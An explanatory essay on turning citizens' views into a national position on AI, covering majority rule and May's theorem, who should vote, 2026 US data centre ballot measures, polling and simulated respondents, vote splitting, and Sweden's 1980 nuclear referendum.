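# Turning Citizens' Values into One National Position on AI, and the Limits of Majority Voting on Technology

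## What a national position on AI is and why majority rule is the usual way to reach one

A national position on artificial intelligence (AI) is a single stance on how AI should develop that a government, pollster or campaign group attributes to a country's citizens as a whole. Governments need one because they must make a single choice on questions such as whether to cap the size of the AI systems that companies may train or whether to sign a treaty, however many views their citizens hold.

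In late November 2026, for example, a committee of the United Nations General Assembly voted on a Russian draft resolution about governing non-military AI. Each delegation could vote yes, vote no or abstain, but could not split its vote to reflect divided opinion at home. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions.

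A government's stance can also differ from what its citizens tell pollsters. In the US, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), but President Donald Trump has resisted slowing it down because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Whether Trump has the national position wrong depends on what a national position is and how one derives it from millions of separate answers.

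### From one person's preference to a collective result

The vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's votes or judgments into one decision. An *AI trajectory* is a course that a country could set for AI development, such as stopping, slowing, continuing under rules or speeding up. A *preference* compares two of these: Ana would rather slow down than speed up. A *ranking* puts all of them in order, and the order has to be consistent, so that if Ana puts slowing above rules and rules above speeding up, she also puts slowing above speeding up. A *preference profile* is the full list of every citizen's ranking. For a country of three people it might look like this:

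| Citizen | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | slow | rules | stop | speed up |
| Ben | rules | slow | speed up | stop |
| Chloe | speed up | rules | slow | stop |

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns such a profile into one collective result. One rule compares the options two at a time and picks the one the majority prefers. Here "rules" beats "slow" (Ben and Chloe prefer it), "speed up" (Ana and Ben) and "stop" (everyone), so the country's position is to continue under rules. Another rule, a dictatorship, copies Chloe's ranking whatever the others think. It also fits the definition, and it produces "speed up" from the same three rankings.

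If three citizens must each vote for one of two options, there are eight possible combinations of votes. A rule can assign the first option, the second or a tie to each combination, so there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that choosing among them without being arbitrary requires further constraints.

### Values, forecasts and policy preferences

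People who talk about "what the public wants from AI" often confuse values, forecasts and policy preferences. *Values* are what matters to a person, *forecasts* are what the person expects AI to do, and *policy preferences* are what the person wants done about it.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. His wish to keep his job reflects a value, and his picture of driverless trucks is a forecast. Neither determines his policy preference, since he could consistently want a ban on driverless trucks, a slower rollout, or a pension for displaced drivers. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah schoolteacher in the same article, complained that the president opposes regulating AI. Her complaint is much closer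 to a policy preference, but it doesn't show which values and forecasts lie behind it.

Suppose a citizen values the benefits of faster AI at 10, a disaster at −100, and slowing down at 0. If she puts the chance of disaster at *p*, she should favour speeding up when 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* is above zero, which holds when *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Her forecast is 5%, which gives 4.5, so she votes to speed up. Her neighbour has the same values but a forecast of 15%, which gives −6.5, so he votes to slow down. Counting their votes would make the country look divided over AI, even though the two disagree only about the probability of disaster.

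Agreement can mislead in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea, since no single forecast of the result would make both of them want it. Similarly, a programmer might vote to speed up AI because he expects it to double his pay, while his employer votes the same way because she expects it to halve what she pays him. If their side wins, at least one of them won't get the result they expected. An ordinary ballot doesn't reveal this conflict because it records only which policy each voter prefers.

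### The forms a position can take

The most familiar form of national position is a single chosen option, such as "continue under rules". A UN vote or a yes-or-no referendum requires this form.

A full ranking is more useful than a first choice alone when that first choice is unavailable. For the three citizens above, pairwise majorities rank rules first, then slowing, then speeding up, then stopping. Suppose a treaty conference offers only a slowdown or an acceleration. A negotiator who knows only that her country favours rules can't tell which to support. If she has the full ranking, she can back the slowdown.

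A national position could also be a set of acceptable options. If the country eliminates every trajectory that some citizen ranks last, it drops "stop" and "speed up" and keeps slowing and rules. This leaves the government some discretion, which may accurately reflect a public that has clear dislikes but no clear favourite.

Finally, a position can be a set of scores, with a number for each option or goal. In the poll reported in the Ortutay and Sanders article, about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Scores can usually be turned into a ranking, and a ranking gives a top option, but the ranking can't be recovered from the top option alone, or the scores from the ranking. Because this poll asked about goals,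 its scores are closer to values than to policy preferences. Two people who both rate human control as extremely important may disagree about whether it requires a halt to development or a licensing scheme.

### The case for majority rule

The usual way to decide a yes-or-no question is by simple majority, meaning that the option with more than half of the votes cast wins. There are several defences of this rule, which rest on different assumptions.

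One argument for majority rule appeals to equality. According to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, some writers argue that any other rule lets a minority frustrate the majority and so, in a sense, rule over it. For example, if 55% of voters want AI development slowed but the law requires 60%, the other 45% get their way.

Majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. The Rae-Taylor theorem builds on this to give a reason for accepting the rule before anyone knows who will win. If a citizen is equally likely to end up favouring either option, and gains 1 if the outcome matches her vote and 0 if it does not, majority rule gives her the highest expected gain. This holds only if everyone has the same amount at stake. As summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, total benefit is greatest if each vote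 is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

The jury theorem, published by the French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet in 1785, applies to questions of fact. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters judge independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

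This seems to be weak support for a national vote on AI, because it applies to forecasts rather than values and requires independent judgments. Citizens who get their expectations about AI from the same few commentators are, as a group, about as reliable as those commentators.

### May's theorem

The best-known formal argument for majority rule needs no assumption about what is at stake or who is well informed. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a choice between two options in which each person backs one, backs the other or is indifferent, and the group result is one option, the other or a tie. He proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

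- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible combination of votes. A tie counts as a result.
- Every voter counts alike. If two people swap ballots, the result stays the same. (The technical name is anonymity.)
- Both options count alike. If every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too. (Neutrality.)
- A vote gained never hurts an option, and when the result is a tie, one vote gained is enough to break it. (Positive responsiveness.)

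Majority rule satisfies all four conditions, and it is the only rule that does. To see why, suppose that 100 people vote on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Because every voter counts equally, the result can depend only on how many people vote each way, not on who cast which vote.

If 100 people split 50–50 between "slow" and "speed up", the rule must declare a tie. Suppose it picked "slow" instead. If all 100 people then changed sides, "speed up" would have to win, because the rule treats the options alike. But the totals would still be 50–50, and a rule that looks only at totals would have to pick "slow" again, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes a win for "speed up". If one person now moves from "speed up" to "slow", the count becomes 51–49 and the extra vote breaks the tie, so "slow" wins. More people moving the same way can't change that result, so "slow" wins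 with any majority. Because the rule treats the options alike, "speed up" also wins whenever it has the majority, which makes the rule majority rule.

With 101 voters and no abstentions, the proof cannot start from a tied vote. A variant of the proof in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) handles this case. Suppose "slow" leads 51–50 but does not win outright. By the first two kinds of equal treatment, "speed up" cannot win outright when it leads 51–50 either. But moving one voter from "slow" to "speed up" turns the first count into the second. Since "speed up" was already winning or tied, the extra vote should make it the sole winner. This contradiction shows that "slow" must win outright when it leads 51–50.

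May's title calls the conditions independent, which means that none of them follows from the other three. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, shows this with four rules that each break exactly one:

| Rule | What it would mean for an AI vote | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, but a tied vote adopts both options | An even split orders the government to slow down and to speed up | One result for every combination of votes |
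| Majority rule, but one person's vote counts twice | The science minister has two votes | Voters count alike |
| One option needs two thirds | Slowing down needs 67%, speeding up only 34% | Options count alike |
| Only a unanimous vote decides anything | One dissenter leaves the country without a position | A vote gained breaks a tie |

Someone who rejects majority rule for a two-way choice about AI must therefore give up at least one of the four conditions. The third is open to challenge where there is good reason to favour one side in advance, as when a jury presumes innocence. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, notes that the fourth is sometimes thought too strong. Even in a country of 50 million voters, it commits the government to a definite stance on a lead of one vote. A ministry that reports "the public is divided"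 unless one side reaches 55% breaks this condition, but many people would call its report more accurate.

### Two options, and no record of intensity

May's theorem covers only choices between two options. May thought his result extended further, because a group could decide every pair by majority and combine the results. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that choices between pairs need not determine a choice from the full set. According to Hansen, he added that with more than two options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. Holliday and Pacuit mention dozens of proposed methods for three or more options. Arrow's own theorem shows that no rule for ranking three or more options meets a different short list of plausible conditions.

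This matters for AI because the usual debate has at least four trajectories, and so at least six possible pairs. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe hold a referendum on whether to slow down or speed up. "Slow" wins by two votes to one, and the procedure meets all of May's conditions. Yet Ben and Chloe would both rather continue under rules than slow down. The vote was fair between the two options on the ballot, but whoever left out the third option influenced the result.

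Majority rule also doesn't account for intensity, meaning how much each person gains or loses from an outcome. Suppose speeding up AI gives 60 citizens slightly cheaper services, worth 1 unit to each, while 40 others lose their trade, worth 5 units to each. "Speed up" wins by 60 votes to 40, although the gains total 60 and the losses 200. May's proof doesn't address this problem because its only input is which side each person takes. If ballots also recorded strength of feeling, other rules could meet May's conditions too.

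Turning citizens' views into a national position starts well before anyone counts votes. Someone has to decide whom to ask and whose votes to add together, draw up the options, word the question and reduce the answers to a figure. They must then choose a voting rule for three or more options, decide how to handle several policies at once, and separate values from forecasts. The last steps are to decide when to require more than a simple majority, whether citizens should deliberate before they answer, and what anyone may then say in the nation's name.

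## Deciding who is asked and whose votes are added together

The result of a majority vote can depend on who is allowed to vote. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings that opened about 546 acres of rural land to data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the city's voters overturned all four on 3 November, with about 80% voting against them. The vote did not include people in the rest of Ohio or people elsewhere who would have used the computers.

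Political theorists call the question of who should belong to the voting group the *boundary problem*, a name Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. Majority rule can't solve it, because a vote needs a list of voters before it can begin. May's theorem takes that list as given.

Voting on who belongs on the list of voters raises the same problem, because someone must first decide who can take part in that vote. Suppose a county has 10,000 voters, 1,000 of them in one town, and people disagree over whether the whole county should vote on a data centre in the town. In the town, 80% want only the town to vote, while in the rest of the county 80% want a say. The town would reject the wider electorate by 800 to 200, but the whole county, including the town, would approve it by 7,400 to 2,600.

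Pollsters have asked Americans who should decide about data centres, and the results are mixed. Voters do not want Congress involved, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, a poll published in July 2026. Yet in a May poll, Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), 61% wanted Congress to turn a voluntary pledge into binding law. Even if the answer had been clear, the pollsters had already assumed, by using a national sample, that the nation was the right group to ask.

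### Who has a claim to a vote

The best-known proposal is the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It explains why a town should not decide alone to dump waste in a river its neighbours drink from. It also seems to suit AI. A translator in Nairobi may lose her job if the US speeds up development, and her father may wait longer for a new medicine if the US stops.

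The principle is hard to apply because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Halting AI development would hurt chip workers in Taiwan, while speeding it up would help them and hurt the translator. In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible option might affect. In practice that gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, which many people would take as a reason to drop the principle.

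Being affected by a decision may not give someone a right to vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice affects each of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

The principle also gives a resident whose well may run dry the same single vote as a distant investor with ten shares in the developer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defended weighting votes by stake, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and much of the disagreement about AI is over what those stakes are.

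A narrower principle gives a vote to everyone who must obey the resulting law. It is closer to what countries do now and keeps the electorate stable from one decision to the next. It excludes people who are affected by a law but don't have to obey it.

Most people affected by US decisions on AI live abroad. The US has about 4% of the world's population and many of the leading AI companies. If all the world's adults voted on American AI policy, Americans would be a small minority, which is hard to reconcile with a country governing itself. Voting by states would not count people equally. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so an Icelander's share of a vote is more than 3,000 times an Indian's.

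Children have to obey the law and will live with its results longest, so both principles seem to include them. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents vote on their behalf. Suppose 40 out of 100 adults have one child each. The parents favor slowing AI down, 26 to 14, and the other adults favor speeding it up, 38 to 22. "Speed up" wins by 52 to 48. If each parent casts a second vote for the child, "slow down" wins by 74 to 66, although no adult has changed their mind.

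Nobody can poll people who are not yet born, and who will be born depends partly on what the living choose. A trustee could vote for them, and Wales already has a commissioner who speaks for future generations. But using a trustee seems to us a poor way of finding out what future people want, because it mostly gives extra weight to the trustee's own forecast. A trustee who expects AI to cure most diseases would press for speed, while one who expects a catastrophe would press for a halt.

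### The data centre votes of 3 November 2026

Governments usually avoid these difficulties by using existing borders. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went towards limits, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The measures varied a good deal:

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
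|---|---|---|
| Ban data centres completely | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some of them, for example only large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| State opposition, without binding anyone | 2 | Passed |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Require voters' approval for certain large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| State support, without binding anyone | 7 | Failed |
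| Allow data centres on a particular site | 5 | Failed |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Require extra review of large projects (the exception) | 1 | Failed |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Its voters decided 325 to 105 against a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved large projects. Voting against extra reviews did not necessarily mean supporting data centres. The rule would not have affected the data centre already under construction there, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The mayor opposed it because it also covered other businesses and would have been expensive for a small city. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the rule, told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a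 sledgehammer’*, that residents had learned of the data centre only about three weeks before construction began.

Much the same applies to a later vote in Clarksville, Arkansas. On 1 December, voters there allowed their local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The builders had already started work. The ballot concerned the financing and did not directly decide whether the data centre would be built (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

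People gave mostly local reasons for opposing data centres. Voters worried about water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on the grid, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

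In Gallup's national poll *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents cited the use of resources such as water and energy as a reason, and about a fifth cited quality of life. Only 14% expressed negative views of AI in general, according to The Washington Times (2026).

This makes the votes weak evidence of how Americans want AI to develop. The clearest sign is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. People who used AI heavily were far less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but the two groups opposed local data centres at almost the same rate, 60% and 64%.

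Many opponents might also accept a data centre in return for money. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would persuade them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% wanted more than $1 million. Hypothetical answers are a rough guide, but they suggest that many of these people object to bearing the costs rather than to AI itself.

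Who was asked also depended on which places held votes. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that, in a September count, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. A town where nobody objects to data centres is unlikely to hold a vote on them. No state held a statewide vote, and a petition for one in Ohio fell short of the 413,487 signatures it needed. Lundry, using a wider count of 47 measures, puts the total at roughly 260,000 votes, or about one for every thousand American adults.

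Still, selection probably isn't the only reason for the result. Trapnell cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres, and in several national polls majorities also oppose having a data centre built in their area. The votes are good evidence that most Americans would rather not live near one.

### One site, two electorates

Whether voters are asked about data centres in their own town or somewhere in the country can reverse the majority, even if nobody is confused or changes sides. Suppose a country has 100 towns with equal populations. In each town, 40% of voters would accept a data centre in their town, 30% want data centres but only elsewhere, and 30% want none anywhere. Nationally, 70% of voters support building data centres somewhere, but 60% of voters in every town oppose building one there.

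A national referendum on building data centres could pass with 70% of the vote, even if each of the country's 100 towns would then vote 60 to 40 against hosting one.

The two votes asked different questions, but the same conflict can arise when the question is identical. Suppose everyone votes on a single data centre in Town 7. It gets 40% support there and 70% in the other 99 towns, because people who want data centres built outside their own town are happy with this one. The national total is 69.7% in favour. Whether the data centre wins a majority therefore depends on whether the count includes only Town 7 or the whole country.

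Something close to this happened in the US in late 2025. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* gives registered voters' answers about building at three distances:

| Where the data centres would go | Support, December 2025 | Oppose, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 45% | 42% |
| In the respondent's local area | 36% | 52% |
| On property near the respondent's home | 23% | 64% |

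On these figures, a national vote would have narrowly approved building, and local votes would have rejected it. By April 2026, only 36% of people nationally supported building and 53% opposed it, so the national and local majorities agreed. The choice of whose votes to add together matters most when those majorities disagree, and that disagreement may disappear within months.

A national vote would impose the data centre on a town where most people reject it, which raises the question of how to protect outvoted minorities. But if towns decide, 70% of the country would go without something they want. Paying residents a rebate might solve this. A developer in Town 7 needs to persuade just over a sixth of the people who would vote no, and in the University of Virginia survey about half of non-supporters named a price of $10,000 or less. But everyone in the area would receive the rebate, which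 the researchers estimate would cost $240 million in a median-sized county.

Grouping can also change the result when everyone answers one question about the whole country. Suppose three districts of 100 voters each elect one representative, who votes as the district's majority wishes. If "speed up" has 51 supporters in the first district, 51 in the second and none in the third, it wins by two representatives to one with the support of only 102 of the 300 voters, or 34%. With more districts, the share needed to win falls towards a quarter. In 101 districts of 101 voters each, 51 supporters in each of 51 districts are enough, or 25.5% of all voters.

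Counting places instead of votes can also make opinion look more uniform. In Lundry's count, the side favouring limits won 46 of 47 measures, or 98%, but received 73% of the votes. Counting only winners hides almost all of the other 27%, about 70,000 votes. Mahoney's article gives the share of voters who rejected data centres as 77%, which is Lundry's figure for the median measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker Lundry built, explains that such a median gives a small village the same weight as a city.

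### From a population to a sample

A poll doesn't depend on which towns happen to hold a vote, but the pollster still has to choose which group to survey. Annenberg surveyed adult citizens, Gallup surveyed adults, and Change Research surveyed registered voters. A poll of registered voters may predict an election well, but it leaves out many people the policy would affect.

The pollster then needs a sample. For a *probability panel*, researchers select people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses, and invite them to join. AP-NORC polls use this kind of panel. People join an *opt-in panel* by signing themselves up, usually online and often for small rewards. The difference matters because pollsters calculate a margin of error from each person's chance of selection. Nobody knows that chance for volunteers, so the margin for an opt-in panel depends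 on a model of who volunteers. In a 2023 Pew Research Center comparison, estimates from opt-in samples were on average about twice as far from known benchmarks as those from probability panels.

Random invitations don't guarantee a representative sample, since many people ignore them. Pollsters try to correct for this *non-response* by weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each of their answers counts double and everyone else's counts as slightly less than one.

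Weighting makes a sample less precise because a few people's answers then have more influence on the result. Annenberg's survey had 1,320 respondents and a reported margin of error of 3.5 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.7 points, and one of about 780 people would have a margin of 3.5. Weighting probably accounts for most of the difference.

A bigger problem is that weighting corrects only for the characteristics the pollster weights by. Annenberg's figures show how leaving out AI use could distort a poll about AI. Among the 21% of respondents who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country. That share was 29% among the 34% who had used it heavily and 40% among the 45% in between, for an overall figure of 39%.

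Suppose that an online panel attracts keen computer users, so that only 5% of its members never use AI and 60% use it heavily. If each group answers as before, the share expecting harm falls to 34%. Weighting by age, education or party is unlikely to correct this, because Annenberg found that the gap between users and non-users remained after accounting for all three. The size of the error depends on the question, however. The same panel would put opposition to local data centres at 60% instead of 61%, because heavy users dislike them about as much as everyone else does.

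Two polls on local data centres disagreed by more than their margins of error. In November 2025, a survey of 1,000 people from YouGov's panel found about 40% in favour of data centres in their area and 32% opposed, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A month later, Change Research found 36% in favour and 52% opposed. Opposition had been growing by about three points a month in Change Research's own polls, so the time between the two surveys explains little of the 20-point gap in opposition. The rest must come from differences in who answered and what the pollsters asked, but we can't separate the two using the published figures.

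By 2026 it was clear that more Americans opposed data centers than supported them, but polls still differed on how many more. Gallup found 71% opposed in March, and the University of Virginia found 65% in June. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reported only 46% opposed and 26% in support in August. Much of this spread reflects differences in how many people took neither side. Among those who took a side, opponents made up 64% in the ITIF poll, about 73% in Gallup's and 81% in Annenberg's.

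### Language models in place of respondents

Because polling is slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing survey respondents with language models. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, created 1,000 imaginary residents for each of two US counties, matching their ages, incomes, jobs and other characteristics to census data. They described a proposed data centre to a language model and had it answer 13 questions as each resident, at a total cost of about $36.

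Among residents simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5, support was 44% and opposition 2% in Taylor County, Texas, while support was 10% and opposition 15% in Loudoun County, Virginia. Their simulated responses included concerns about water and utility bills, which real Americans share. Wu and colleagues did not survey real residents of either county, so they couldn't measure the error directly. They warn that simulated opinions may not substitute for real ones.

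Their results do allow a minimum estimate of the error. When the researchers repeated the Taylor County survey with Alibaba's Qwen-Max, 91% of the simulated residents expected the data centre to be good for the economy, compared with 20% with GPT-5. Whatever the true figure is, at least one of the models must be wrong by 35 points or more. On distrust of the government's ability to regulate the project, GPT-5 gave 40% and Qwen almost zero, so at least one must be wrong by about 20 points or more.

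The combination of answers is also odd. In GPT-5's answers for Taylor County, 97% were worried about the environment but only 2% opposed the data centre. In Gallup's national poll, 78% of people who worried about the environment were opposed. Texans near an existing data centre probably don't differ that much from the country as a whole.

Models may also miss changes in opinion. The researchers used models available in September 2025. In Change Research's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. A model trained before most of that rise can't account for it unless somebody supplies newer polls.

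Wu and colleagues suggest checking the models' answers against a small survey of real people and using the size of the errors to put a range around later answers. They lacked the money to do this. If errors of 35 points were common, the real figure behind a simulated result of 20% could be anywhere from zero to 55%, a range too wide to show which side has the majority.

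## Drawing up the list of options

After deciding whom to ask, a government or pollster has to decide which options to offer. Suppose 55% of voters want AI development slowed in some way and 45% want full speed. If the ballot offers those two options, slowing down wins. Now suppose the ballot splits slowing down into a licensing scheme for large AI systems, which gets 30% of first choices, and a cap on the computing power used to train them, which gets 25%. If the option with the most first choices wins, full speed wins with 45%, even though the other 55% like it least.

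This is *vote splitting*. No voter has changed their mind. Both versions of the slowdown may be sensible policies, but a supporter of full speed who controlled the list would have good reason to add the second one.

### Near-copies of an option

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a requirement that rules out this kind of result. He called two options *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one of two clones leaves the result unchanged, unless the removed clone was the winner, in which case the other clone wins.

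Plurality voting fails the test because a copy takes votes from the original, but other rules fail it because a copy can help the original win. Under the Borda count, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. With two options, "slow down" beats "full speed" by 55 points to 45. If a second version of "full speed" is added and everyone ranks it just below the first, "slow down" gets 110 points (two from each of its 55 supporters), while the original "full speed" gets 145 (two from each of its 45 supporters and one from each of the other 55 voters). *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that enough copies can overturn any Borda lead, provided at least one voter prefers the losing option.

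According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), only one of the well-known rules Tideman examined passed. Its single-winner form is *instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. In the AI example, the cap is eliminated first, its 25% goes to licensing, and licensing beats full speed by 55% to 45%. A later, corrected version of Tideman's own rule, Ranked Pairs, also passes, as does a rule named after Markus Schulze. Both use majority comparisons between pairs of options. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) describes such rules as much more complicated than instant runoff and harder to persuade voters to accept.

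Real policies are rarely perfect clones. Of every 100 voters, 25 favour the cap. Suppose 11 of those 25 prefer full speed to licensing because they think licensing would hand the industry to a few large companies. Instant runoff still eliminates the cap first, but full speed now beats licensing by 56 votes to 44. If the organisers had left licensing off the list, and its supporters had preferred the cap to full speed, the cap would have won by 55 to 45. Including licensing would then change the winner, even though 89 of the 100 voters rank the two slowdowns next to each other.

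*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more options, none of the three rules is fully protected against near-copies, however close they are. With three options, the rules can meet a weaker version of the requirement. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and deliberation experiments, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner. A good voting rule therefore reduces the harm from a badly drawn list but does not eliminate it.

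### The Swedish nuclear referendum of 1980

The best-known case of a disputed list of options in a vote on technology is Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, held on 23 March 1980. Sweden then had six reactors running, four ready to start and two under construction. Opponents of nuclear power had long asked for a referendum, and parliament had refused. After the accident at Three Mile Island in the US in March 1979, Olof Palme, who led the pro-nuclear Social Democrats, suddenly agreed to one. Johansson and Westerståhl (1998) argue in *Kärnkraftsavvecklingen*, a book highly critical of the phase-out, that he largely wanted to keep the issue out of that September's election because it had contributed to his defeat in the previous one.

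The ballot offered three "lines". Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official report, gives their full texts and the result:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists |
| Reactors | Use at most twelve, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows | Same text as line 1 | Close the six in service within ten years and start no others |
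| Other policies | None | Public ownership of nuclear plants, limits on electric heating in new homes, a tax on excess hydropower profits | No uranium mining, no reactor exports, more energy saving and renewables |
| Votes | 904,968 | 1,869,344 | 1,846,911 |
| Share | 18.9% | 39.1% | 38.7% |

Another 157,103 voters, or 3.3%, handed in blank ballots. Turnout was 75.6%.

Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front of the ballot paper, with line 2's extra policies on the back. Holmberg and Hedberg (2013) write in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* that the Social Democrats and Conservatives did not want to back a joint proposal and saw an advantage in having two "pro-nuclear" lines against one "anti-nuclear" line. The Centre Party and the Communists voted against the three-way ballot in parliament and lost. Johansson and Westerståhl attribute the three-way ballot to the Social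 Democrats' wish to avoid campaigning with the Conservatives. On their account, public ownership was a convenient point of difference, while the shared text kept Conservative votes on the same side.

*The Referendum*, by the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, gives a different account. It says the ballot at first had one "slow stop" and one "quick stop", and that the Social Democrats added a second slow stop to split the vote when opinion clearly favoured the quick one. Polling doesn't support that timing. Holmberg and Hedberg found that pro-nuclear opinion had pulled ahead in the autumn of 1979, and that support for the ballot options barely moved during the formal campaign.

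The campaigners' explanation is also doubtful because a second proposal for a slow stop should take votes mainly from the first. The extra line could reduce the vote for line 3 only by attracting people who would never have voted for the Conservatives' proposal. There probably were some. Most of the people who turned against nuclear power after the referendum were Social Democratic supporters who had already opposed it in 1979 but had then voted for line 2. So the campaigners may have been right that the extra line reduced their vote, even if they were wrong about how.

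### What the Swedish voters decided

The referendum was advisory and had no rule for determining a winner, so people could add up the votes for the lines in different ways. Twelve days after the vote, a CIA memorandum, *Sweden* (1980), described it as a 58% to 39% victory for expanding nuclear power from six reactors to as many as twelve. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* took a similar view. But under the ballot's wording, the same 58% had voted for a slow phase-out, and nearly 97% for a phase-out of some kind. No line gave voters the option of keeping nuclear power permanently.

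Folkkampanjen added lines 2 and 3 together instead, and argued that their combined vote, about 78%, obliged parliament to limit electric heating.

No single line had a majority, and line 2 led line 3 by only 22,433 votes. If just over 1% of line 2's voters had switched to line 1, line 3 would have come first, even though the same number of people would have voted to run twelve reactors.

Researchers also interviewed voters about the policy they wanted. The table groups the answers that Johansson and Westerståhl reprint. The last column combines the three groups in proportion to the votes for each line.

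| Policy the voter wanted | Line 1 voters | Line 2 voters | Line 3 voters | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the reactors within ten years, or at once | 3% | 10% | 87% | 39% |
| Use twelve reactors until they wear out, then stop | 18% | 51% | 8% | 27% |
| Use twelve and decide later about new ones | 69% | 35% | 2% | 28% |
| Build more than twelve | 8% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| No answer | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

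Both main readings are partly right. Nearly six in ten wanted to use the twelve reactors, as the CIA's analysts supposed, but about two thirds wanted nuclear power to end eventually. *Rekordstort stöd för att använda kärnkraften* (Holmberg, 2009) gives a matching figure of 66% for the time of the referendum. A yes-or-no vote on running the twelve reactors would probably have looked like a victory for nuclear power, and one on phasing it out like a defeat.

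The table also shows why it's misleading to call the 58% a majority for a slow phase-out. Despite the ballot paper's wording, more than three quarters of line 1's voters wanted to keep open the possibility of new reactors or to build more straight away. Only about half of the voters for lines 1 and 2 combined wanted nuclear power to end.

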